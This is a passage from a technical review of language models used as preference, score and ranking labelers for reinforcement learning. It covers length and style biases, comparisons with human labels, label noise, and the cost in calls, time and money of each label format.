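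A labeler's choices can also contradict one another across pairs, as when it prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C. In the same study, this happened in 10.8% of samples with the smaller model and 7.6% with the larger one. Brocai and Becker separated contradictions that involve ties from full circles, where the labeler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They counted a pair as a tie if the answer changed with the order of the texts, and found essentially no full circles. In most of the contradictions, A tied with B and B with C, but the labeler could tell A from C, as one would expect if the three texts differed in quality by small steps.

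A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each item a single number, so it cannot reproduce a circle of preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If these three results occur equally often, the loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. A circle therefore wastes three labels but doesn't by itself push the rewards in a wrong direction. Numeric scores can't form a circle because they always put items in some order, although the order may be wrong.

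### From favoring length to penalizing it

Early language-model labelers tended to favor longer answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested this by taking 23 answers that contained lists and padding them with reworded copies of the list items. All the models tested sometimes preferred the padded answers, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others.

By 2026, the bias had reversed in several leading models. Lukassen and colleagues used 500 math and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded one answer with redundant sentences. In a second test on 150 of these questions, it rewrote an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. In a third, on 150 more general questions, the researchers added an invented citation. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of comparisons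 that the altered answer won.

| Labeler | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer | Emotional tone on better answer | Citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 | −16 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 | −61 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 | −77 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 | −55 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 | −60 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 | −70 | −38 |
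| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 | −68 | −36 |

Tests that pad only the worse answer would miss this bias against padding. The 2026 models already rejected the worse answer almost every time, so padding it could hardly lower its share of wins. Padding the better answer made them choose it 10 to 19 percentage points less often.

Some of this may not be bias. The prompt told the models to ignore length, but the two answers differed mainly in clarity, and redundant sentences make an answer less clear. The angry rewrites scolded the reader, and one invented citation attributed a remark about a bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela. It may be reasonable to mark down such answers. Padding and invented citations made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to pick an answer, but made the 2026 models less likely to pick it. The study tested only pairs, so it doesn't show whether scores from the same models would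 have changed less.

Biases can also affect labels without changing the winner. In the tests of typed decision models, emotional tone, citations, a claimed majority opinion and swapped positions each left the typical model's choice the same but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of all prompts. Soft labels pass these shifts on to the reward model, while plain 0 and 1 labels do not. Soft labels are useful because they record small differences in quality, but this also makes them sensitive to small biases.

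### Correcting for length

One way to correct for length is to add it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(r_1-r_2)+\beta(\ell_1-\ell_2)]}}$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\beta$ measures how strongly length affects the labeler. Once both parts are fitted, the agent trains only on the rewards $r$. Suppose a labeler prefers one answer with probability 0.73, or log-odds of 1. If that answer is 200 words longer than the other and $\beta$ is 0.5 per 100 words, length accounts for the whole preference, and the reward gap is zero.

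$\beta$ is hard to estimate because longer answers are sometimes better for being more complete, and ordinary preferences don't separate that benefit from a bias toward length. If $\beta$ absorbs both, the correction also removes reward for completeness. Tests with padded answers avoid this problem by adding length without adding content. The estimate also has to come from the labeler in use. For a 2026 model that penalizes padding, $\beta$ may be negative, and a correction borrowed from an older model would then make the bias worse.

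*FairJudge* (2026) cites Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark, as a correction for length bias. Researchers can also correct numeric scores this way, by estimating how a score changes with length and subtracting that amount.

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't reveal length or style bias, because the longer or more confident answer stays longer or more confident in either position. A labeler can therefore make the same choice in both orders every time and still be choosing based on length or style.

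### Length in an agent's record

For an agent, length can mean a longer final answer or transcript, or more tool calls, steps or video frames. A research agent might repeat searches that add nothing, and a robot might take 300 steps to open a drawer that another opens in 100. Zhang and colleagues list a preference for length among the sources of noise in scores for agents, but they did not test it separately. Their tournaments compare attempts in both orders, which addresses position bias but not length bias.

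Many robot studies avoid comparing clips of unequal length. RL-VLM-F compares single images, and PLARE shows three frames from each segment, so neither side can look longer. Lengths can differ when a labeler compares whole attempts, particularly if the slower attempt produces more frames. Sampling the same number of frames from each would remove that difference but would also hide real inefficiency.

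The evidence on length and style here comes from text answers and may not carry over to images or trajectories. Position bias also occurs with images; Ovis2, for example, mostly chose the second image. For text, Shi and colleagues found that position bias depended only weakly on prompt length, but agent transcripts can be much longer than the answers they tested.

Researchers could adapt the padding test to agents by taking a trajectory, adding pauses or repeated tool calls that change nothing, and collecting scores and preferences before and after. The label should get slightly worse if efficiency matters and stay the same otherwise. Any improvement would show that the labeler rewards length.

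## Language-model labels compared with human labels

To find out whether a language model can replace human labelers, researchers have to compare the two. Many studies instead compare the model with ground-truth labels from the simulator or with a scripted labeler, a program that adds mistakes to the ground-truth labels.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a scripted labeler for simulated walking and running tasks. It labeled two segments equal if their returns were close, and in some tests it reported the wrong preference with a fixed probability. Such tests measure how well a training method copes with random errors, but not how well it would cope with the mistakes people make, which are not random in this way.

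### What matching the simulator shows

The main robot studies compare language-model labels with labels from the simulator's reward. Wang and colleagues describe these ground-truth preferences as, in theory, an upper limit on performance. Agents trained on a language model's preferences matched or beat that limit on six of seven tasks. They beat it on sweeping, probably because of the flaw in the simulator's reward described earlier. The comparison therefore shows that the language model's labels were about as useful as a programmer's imperfect reward, but not whether human labels would have produced better agents.

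The ranking study by Katkuri and colleagues also had no human labelers. Its oracle far outperformed the best language-model labels on the door (100% to 54%) and the button (88% to 45%), but not on the drawer. If the oracle received the simulator's reward at every step, as the name suggests, those two gaps may have arisen because the labels were wrong, or because a few hundred answers were too few even if they were right. Having too few answers would also have been a problem with a human labeler answering the same questions.

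Agents trained on real human preferences can also fall well short of perfect. Yang and colleagues used an existing set of human labels for pressing a button from above in Meta-World. Three training methods using these labels gave success rates of 50%, 70% and 71%. These results can't be compared with those of the ranking study, because the agents learned only from recorded behavior and had a different button task. But the differences among the three rates came entirely from the training method, which is a reason not to treat any single success rate as a measure of label quality.

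### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) divides the labeling between people and a model, LIV, which measures how closely an image matches a sentence such as "push and close a drawer". The method, PrefVLM, adds up this similarity over the 50 steps of each segment and prefers the segment with the higher total. Each of these preferences therefore comes from the difference between two numeric scores.

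PrefVLM then checks each label against the current reward model, using the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the label:

- If this number is low, the reward model agrees well enough and PrefVLM keeps the label.
- If it is above 6.9, the reward model gives the label a probability below 0.1%, and PrefVLM reverses the label.
- In between, PrefVLM sends a random selection of pairs to people, up to a fixed budget. Their answers train the reward model and also adjust LIV to the task.

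On five Meta-World tasks, with five runs each, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. People supplied about one in 30 of the total budget of 30,000 labels. PrefVLM also beat PEBBLE at the same number of human labels when the pairs for people were chosen at random, but by a smaller margin. When Ghosh and colleagues moved an adjusted model to a related task, such as from closing a door to closing a drawer, 500 human labels were enough to match PEBBLE with 2,000.

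Without human labels, the method had no meaningful success using LIV's preferences. The filter didn't help, because it relied on a reward model trained on the same bad labels. This result is weak evidence about models such as Gemini, which can describe two images and then choose between them. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP and BLIP-2, which also score similarity, solved only CartPole, while Gemini's preferences also worked on much harder tasks.

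More basically, PrefVLM may not compare the model with people, because the paper doesn't say who gave the human labels. PEBBLE's drawer experiments used ground-truth labels, and studies that build on PEBBLE often do the same. If PrefVLM's "human" labels also came from a program, the experiment shows how many error-free labels the model can replace. Real people might help less, because PrefVLM gives them the hardest pairs to label. Many of those pairs are probably nearly equal, and people make mistakes on them too.

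### Human and language-model preferences for text

The clearest direct comparison with human labels is the 2023 Google study that introduced the expected scores described earlier. Lee and colleagues trained agents to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful or harmless conversations. Some agents learned from existing human preference labels and others from labels from PaLM 2 Large, then a leading Google model. The agents and their reward models started from the same small version of PaLM 2. Human evaluators, who ideally would not know the source of the labels, ranked the finished agents' answers.

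The first two rows of the table give the share of comparisons that an agent won against the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the last row gives the share of answers that evaluators called harmless.

| Task | Human preferences | Preferences from PaLM 2 Large | Direct scores from PaLM 2 Extra-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% | 74% |
| Helpful conversation | 64% | 63% | 66% |
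| Harmless conversation | 76% | 88% | – |

Agents trained on language-model preferences won 50% of direct comparisons against agents trained on human preferences for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation, neither significantly different from an even split. They did significantly better on harmlessness. Both kinds of training made answers longer, which can sway evaluators, but both agents still beat the starting model after a correction for length.

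Lee and colleagues used the expected scores from a small labeler directly as the reward, without a reward model, and compared this with training on preferences from the same labeler. On summaries, the agent trained on scores won 74% of comparisons with the starting model, against 68% for the agent trained on preferences, and it won 60% of their direct comparisons. The format of the labels may not explain this difference, because the agent trained on preferences also relied on a fitted reward model, which became outdated as the agent changed. They credit the improvement to removing that model. The researchers didn't compare the score-trained agent directly with one trained on human labels, so the two agents' similar win rates against the starting model (74% and 73%) are only indirect evidence that they are equally good.

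Mixing human and language-model preferences was no better than using human preferences alone. PrefVLM's gain from mixing may come from choosing which pairs people label, or from starting with so few human labels.

### What agreement with people measures

Lee and colleagues also found that PaLM 2 Large picked the same summary as the human labeler 78% of the time. Earlier work had estimated that people agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the team tested it only on pairs where the human labeler had been highly confident.

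Even a perfect labeler would not reach 100% on such a test. Suppose two people are each right with probability $a$ and make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.75$$

This gives $a=0.85$, so a labeler that was always right would agree with one person's labels only 85% of the time. Agreement can also be high because the model and the person share a bias.

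Lower agreement with human labels doesn't always produce a much worse agent. PaLM 2 Extra-Small matched the human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, 15 points below the large model. The agent trained on its preferences beat the starting model 68% of the time, and the agent trained on the large model's preferences did so 71% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant. A reward model can average out many scattered errors. In a separate test of two agents, however, the one trained on labels that agreed more with people's did significantly better.

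For agents that use tools, Zhang and colleagues report 73.9% agreement between language models and people on ArenaRL's travel and research benchmarks. This check covered the models that evaluated the finished agents, not the labels used in training, although Qwen3-Max was used for both. The agreement makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to produce answers that Qwen3-Max labels favorably. But 73.9% is hard to interpret without a figure for how often people agreed with each other. The check also doesn't show whether people would agree more with a model's comparisons or with its scores.

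### People also answer differently when the question changes

People's judgments depend on the format they are asked to use, so human labels are not a fixed standard for testing each format. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings of the same answers often contradict each other, whether they come from people or language models. The explanations people gave suggest why. When they rated answers one at a time, they mostly described what was good about each and gave both high marks. When they compared the answers, they looked for differences, and one person rejected an answer for being "a bit unnatural". A language model that agrees with people's preferences may therefore disagree with their ratings without being wrong.

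*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) measured how closely people agree when they judge visual appeal using pairs or scores. The rank correlation between one person's ordering and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. People used the five-point scale very differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 and the share of scores at either extreme ranging from 10% to 81%. They also differed in how they judged pairs, though less so. Some never declared a tie, while one did so for about a quarter of pairs. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

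People also vary in how they rate robot behavior. White and colleagues tested their rating method with both human and synthetic ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated trajectories for a newer method called R4. The raters used different numbers of classes and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, which a simulated labeler would not do. Agents trained on simulated ratings still did only slightly better than those trained on the human ratings. Inconsistent human ratings can thus still train a reasonable agent, although eight people are too few to show how general this is.

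### How noisy human labels are

Two 2026 studies give startlingly high estimates of human label noise, and both need careful reading.

Yang and colleagues examined two datasets of human preferences about how a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The preferences contradicted the simulator's reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. The researchers conclude that the labels are exceptionally noisy, but careless answers would push disagreement toward 50%, not past it. Unless the excess is due to chance, people must have been judging by something other than the reward total.

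Human preferences might differ from a ranking by total reward for ordinary reasons. Suppose that in one segment, the pen moves steadily toward its target and the rewards are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. In the other, it stays halfway, with a reward of 0.5 at each of four steps. The second segment has the higher total, 2.0 against 1.9, but many people would prefer the first because it ends near the goal. The reward may also include irrelevant terms, as it does in the sweeping task, or give different totals to two segments that look identical.

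The performance of agents trained on these labels doesn't establish whether the labels are accurate. Two methods scored between 70 and 89 on the pen tasks, which seems too high for labels that are mostly wrong, but a third scored below 15. All three learned from recorded behavior, so an agent can do well by copying good recordings even if the labels are poor. Yang and colleagues' method includes a term for imitating the recorded actions on these tasks.

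The other estimates cover text. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags likely labeling errors, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Labeler | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
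| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Cleanlab flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one. Nobody rechecked the flagged labels by hand, so some may be correct but hard to predict. Cleanlab can also miss a consistent bias, because the classifier learns it too. The low figure for UltraFeedback therefore shows that its language-model labels are predictable, but doesn't establish that they are correct.

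The format may account for part of the range. Pan and colleagues train reward models on single answers with numeric labels, while HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons. If the preferred answer in each pair is labeled good and the rejected one bad, many sensible preferences will look like errors, because the worse of two excellent answers is labeled bad and the better of two poor ones is labeled good. In that case, the 39% and 48% may partly measure what is lost by turning preferences into absolute labels.

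HH-RLHF also supplied the human preferences for the conversation tasks in the Google study. Matching or beating agents trained on those labels is easier than matching agents trained on careful expert judgments. With SHP, Lee and colleagues found that neither human nor language-model preferences led to a meaningful improvement once they corrected for length.

Removing a few careless labelers would not make human labels consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the variation in each person's answers on a theme with what random answering would produce. Most people were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied along a continuous range, with no separate group of bad labelers. People can also consistently reward the wrong things. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), refusals to answer lowered people's overall scores strongly, while factual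 errors lowered them much less. A language model that checks facts could therefore be right when it disagrees with such scores.

### Replacing people, format by format

The evidence for replacing human labelers is strongest for pairwise preferences on short texts, where agents trained on language-model labels performed as well as those trained on ordinary human labels. The robot studies support a narrower claim, that a language model's preferences can replace a programmer's reward on some tasks. Success rates in the simulator don't measure how these preferences compare with those of people watching the same robot.

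Numeric scores from language models have been compared with human labels only indirectly, in the Google study. Human scores may also be easier to match than human comparisons, since people agree less when they score than when they compare. A language model could be a good substitute for human scorers and still be worse than people who compare pairs. The same applies to ratings. Using a single model avoids the differences between one rater's "average" and another's, but the model's ratings can shift when the wording of the goal changes.

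The argument for using language models to rank items is mostly practical. Katkuri and colleagues point out that people struggle to order several similar items and get tired, while a model can produce thousands of rankings. Their experiment didn't test whether the model's rankings were as accurate as a person's.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that combine many biased language-model labels with a few good human ones, with guarantees about recovering human preferences. A small human sample is also enough for a first check on a new task. If two people and the model each label the same 300 pairs, an agreement rate near 75% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether the model agrees with each person about as often as the two people agree with each other, provided that all three answer the same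 form of question.

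## What each kind of label costs

Researchers usually report the cost of labels as the number of calls to the language model, but one call may contain a single small image while another contains several long transcripts. The label format that needs the fewest calls is therefore not always the quickest or the cheapest.

### Counting calls for eight attempts

Suppose a language-model agent makes $N$ attempts at one task. Scoring each attempt once takes $N$ calls, and ranking them all together takes one. Comparing every pair takes

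$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

calls, or twice that if the labeler sees each pair in both orders to offset position bias. A knockout tournament needs $N-1$, since each comparison removes one attempt and only the winner stays. The seeded elimination in ArenaRL adds $N-1$ comparisons with an anchor attempt to set the draw, which makes $2N-2$.

In the table, "waves" are groups of calls that can run at the same time. A tournament can't start its second round until it has the results of the first.

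| Format | Calls for N attempts | N = 8 | N = 16 | Attempts the labeler reads, N = 8 | Waves, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Single elimination | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 3 |
| One score per attempt | N | 8 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Swiss tournament | (N/2) log₂ N | 12 | 32 | 24 | 3 |
| Seeded elimination | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 28 | 4 |
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 56 | 1 |
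| One score for each of six criteria | 6N | 48 | 96 | 48 | 1 |
| All pairs, both orders | N(N − 1) | 56 | 240 | 112 | 1 |

Single elimination takes one call fewer than scoring, but the labeler has to read almost twice as much. Scoring can also take more calls than comparing every pair. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang and colleagues used five to seven criteria per request, and some of their scoring methods made a separate call for each criterion. That comes to 40 to 56 calls for eight attempts, compared with 28 for all pairs.

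Their tournaments can also compare more than two attempts at once. If each comparison covers $G$ attempts, $W$ of them advance, and the whole tournament runs $M$ times, the number of calls is

$$M\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{N}{G}\left(\frac{W}{G}\right)^{t-1}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds. For eight attempts in groups of two, one tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls. In groups of four with two advancing, it takes 2 + 1 = 3 calls and stops with two finalists. The labeler reads nearly the same amount either way, 14 attempts in the first case and 12 in the second.

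Going from 8 attempts to 16 roughly doubles the calls for seeded elimination and more than quadruples them for all pairs. But larger groups produced better agents in ArenaRL, where the win rate on travel planning was 20.8% with groups of two, 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. Zhang and colleagues judged each pair in both orders, so their seeded tournament took 28 calls for eight attempts, the same number as judging every possible pair in one order. For research reports, which have much longer transcripts, they went back to groups of eight to speed up training.

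### Running time

Yang and colleagues measured how long one training epoch took with each kind of reward. The tournaments in the table compare two attempts at a time.

| Reward | Calls per request, as published | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 hours |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 hours |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours |
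| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours |

One tournament took five times as long as scoring, even though it made one fewer call. The published figure of 8 calls is too low for three of the five scoring methods, because they scored each criterion separately. With six criteria, the five methods would average 32 calls per request. That is more calls than comparing all pairs requires, yet scoring took about an eighth of the time.

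The extra comparisons explain little of the gap. A single tournament took 48 hours longer than scoring, while each additional tournament added only 3 to 5 hours. Waiting for earlier rounds might account for some of the gap, but comparing all pairs involves no such wait and was the slowest method. It took over 15 hours longer than four tournaments, although both use the same number of calls and show the labeler the same number of attempts.

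One possible explanation is that agents trained on comparisons made more searches or wrote longer reports, which would slow down both the agent and the labeler. The study doesn't test this, and each tournament and pairwise time comes from a single run. The figures show that comparisons can be slow in practice, but don't reliably predict how long another project would take.

The labeler in these experiments ran on the team's own hardware, so the team paid no fee per call. Full training runs with tournaments used between about 1,700 and 3,650 GPU hours.

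### How a reward model limits the bill

Yang and colleagues trained directly on the labeler's judgments, so every new attempt needed new labels. With 16 requests per batch and 600 training steps, the first epoch would have produced about 9,600 groups of attempts. Labeling them would take roughly 77,000 calls to score each attempt once, or 269,000 to compare every pair within each group.

Most of the robot studies need far fewer calls because they fit a reward model to a sample of labels. The number of calls is

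$$\text{labeling rounds}\times\text{questions per round}\times\text{calls per question}$$

and the agent's steps don't appear in it. In the ranking study by Katkuri and colleagues, 182 rounds with four questions each gave 728 calls.

A longer run needs more calls if researchers keep asking questions at the same rate, but they can stop asking at any point. In ERL-VLM, Luu and colleagues asked 50 questions every 5,000 steps, up to a limit of 10,000 questions in a million steps. A labeler that scores every step directly has to be called until the agent's training ends.

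Making fewer calls also reduces waiting time. Katkuri and colleagues limited their program to 80 requests per minute. At that rate, 728 calls take at least 9 minutes, while scoring each of the run's 100,000 steps would take almost 21 hours.

For the same number of calls, the study's rankings contained up to two and a half times as many images as its pairs. The 728 pairs contained 1,456 images, while 728 rankings of three contained 2,184 and 728 rankings of five contained 3,640.

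### What the smallest budget lost

When Katkuri and colleagues asked for one three-image ranking per round instead of four such rankings, a run took 182 calls instead of 728, and the average success rate on the drawer task fell. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in each of the five runs, for rewards learned from whole rankings ("full") and from the implied pairs ("split").

| Run | Full, 728 calls | Full, 182 calls | Split, 728 calls | Split, 182 calls |
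|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | 65 | 90 | 95 |
| 3 | 80 | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| 4 | 35 | 85 | 75 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Average | 74 | 49 | 83 | 55 |

Results varied widely around the averages. With 182 calls, three of the ten agents never opened the drawer in the final test, while five others succeeded at least 80% of the time. Some runs did better with fewer labels. A paired t-test gives p = 0.39 for the full rankings and p = 0.23 for the split ones, so five runs are too few to show that the smaller budget lowered the average.

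The clearer danger is complete failure. None of the ten runs with 728 calls failed completely, but extra labels don't always prevent it. On the door task, going from 182 to 910 rankings raised one run from 0% to 100% and another from 65% to 75%, but left the third at 10%. Choosing images from different stages of the task helped greatly on the drawer task and may also guard against failure. It adds no calls if a program can recognize the stages without asking the labeler.

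### Discarded answers and second requests

Many pairwise methods discard pairs when the labeler sees no difference, but they still pay for the call. If a question takes $a$ requests, the labeler answers it in $b$ orders, and the researchers discard a share $d$ of the answers, then

$$\text{calls per usable label}=\frac{a\,b}{1-d}$$

In the PLARE study, Gemini rated between 3% and 36% of pairs as equal, depending on the task. With one request per pair, that would mean between 1.03 and 1.56 requests per usable label. A two-stage prompt doubles this to between 2.1 and 3.1. Also presenting each pair in both orders would raise it to between 4.1 and 6.3, even if the labeler always gave the same answer in both orders.

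Luu and colleagues cite the discarded pairs as an argument for ratings, since every valid rating is usable. Both kinds of label take two requests per question, though, so 10,000 questions take 20,000 requests either way. On the Meta-World tasks, those questions require 10,000 images for ratings and 20,000 for pairs.

The one-stage prompts in the ranking study allow no ties, so the program discards only invalid answers. Each invalid ranking of five deprives the reward model of ten implied pairs. The program doesn't retry after an invalid answer, so these failures reduce the number of labels without adding calls.

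### The price of one robot run

Katkuri and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists the model at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. These rates took effect on July 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*.

Images also count as input tokens. OpenAI divides an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and charges 1.2 tokens per patch for this model. The images in the ranking study measured 300 by 300 pixels, so each needs 10 × 10 patches, or 120 tokens. A request with $K$ images, $t$ tokens of text and $o$ tokens of output therefore costs, in dollars,

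$$\frac{0.20\,(t+120K)+1.20\,o}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The table assumes 100 tokens of instructions and 10 tokens for the answer. For the two-stage prompt, it also assumes a 200-token analysis and a second request with 300 tokens of text and no images. The table includes scores for comparison, but the study didn't use them.

| Labels for one run | Calls | Images | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 rankings of three | 182 | 546 | $0.02 |
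| 728 scores | 728 | 728 | $0.04 |
| 728 pairs, one-stage | 728 | 1,456 | $0.06 |
| 728 rankings of three | 728 | 2,184 | $0.08 |
| 728 rankings of five | 728 | 3,640 | $0.11 |
| 728 pairs, two-stage | 1,456 | 1,456 | $0.28 |
| A score for every step | 100,000 | 100,000 | $5.60 |

Two-stage pairs cost more than twice as much as rankings of five, although they contain fewer than half as many images. Writing the analysis accounts for about two thirds of their cost, because output tokens are six times as expensive as input tokens. A one-stage pair contains two images but costs only about 1.4 times as much as a score, because both need the same instructions. One-stage pairs are therefore cheaper than scores for a fixed number of images. Scoring both images of all 728 pairs separately would cost $0.08.

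At these prices, cost is hardly a reason to choose one label format over another for small images. Reducing the ranking budget from 728 calls to 182 saves about 6 cents, which is not worth it if it makes a failed run more likely. Even 20,000 two-stage pairs, the largest budget in RL-VLM-F, would cost about $7.60. They would have cost five times as much before the price cut, at the rates of $1.00 and $6.00 listed in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum.

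### The price of long transcripts

The format matters much more when the labeler has to read long transcripts. Suppose each attempt contains 10,000 tokens, the instructions and criteria add 500, and training covers 9,600 groups of eight attempts. At Luna's input price, and ignoring the short answers, the bill would be:

| Format | Input tokens per group | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 80,500 | $155 |
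| One score per attempt | 84,000 | $161 |
| Single elimination | 143,500 | $276 |
| All pairs | 574,000 | $1,102 |
| All pairs, both orders | 1,148,000 | $2,204 |

With GPT-5.6 Terra, the next model up, each of these figures would be ten times as high, which comes to about $22,000 for all pairs in both orders. Prompt caching could reduce the bill for pairs, because each attempt appears in seven comparisons and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has stored from an earlier request.

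A full ranking is cheap here but can become expensive for larger groups. OpenAI doubles the input price for the whole request if a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Sixteen attempts of 18,000 tokens each, the maximum length in the study by Yang and colleagues, total 288,000 tokens. Ranking them in one call would cost almost twice as much as scoring each in a separate call.

### The price of human labels

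The cost of a human label depends mainly on how long it takes to make. Contractors in the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short clips, so one person would need 36 to 61 minutes to make 728 comparisons. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, each label would cost 1.3 to 2.1 cents, and all 728 would cost $9 to $15. At late-2026 prices, Luna's one-stage preferences cost about 0.008 cents each, and its two-stage preferences cost about 0.04 cents each.

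The human figure leaves out recruiting, training and checking the labelers, and longer trajectories would take more time to judge. Still, having two people label 300 pairs each, as a check on the language model, would cost only about $7.50 to $12.50 at the same wage. That is many times the price of all the model's labels for one robot run, but little compared with the cost of training an agent on wrong labels.
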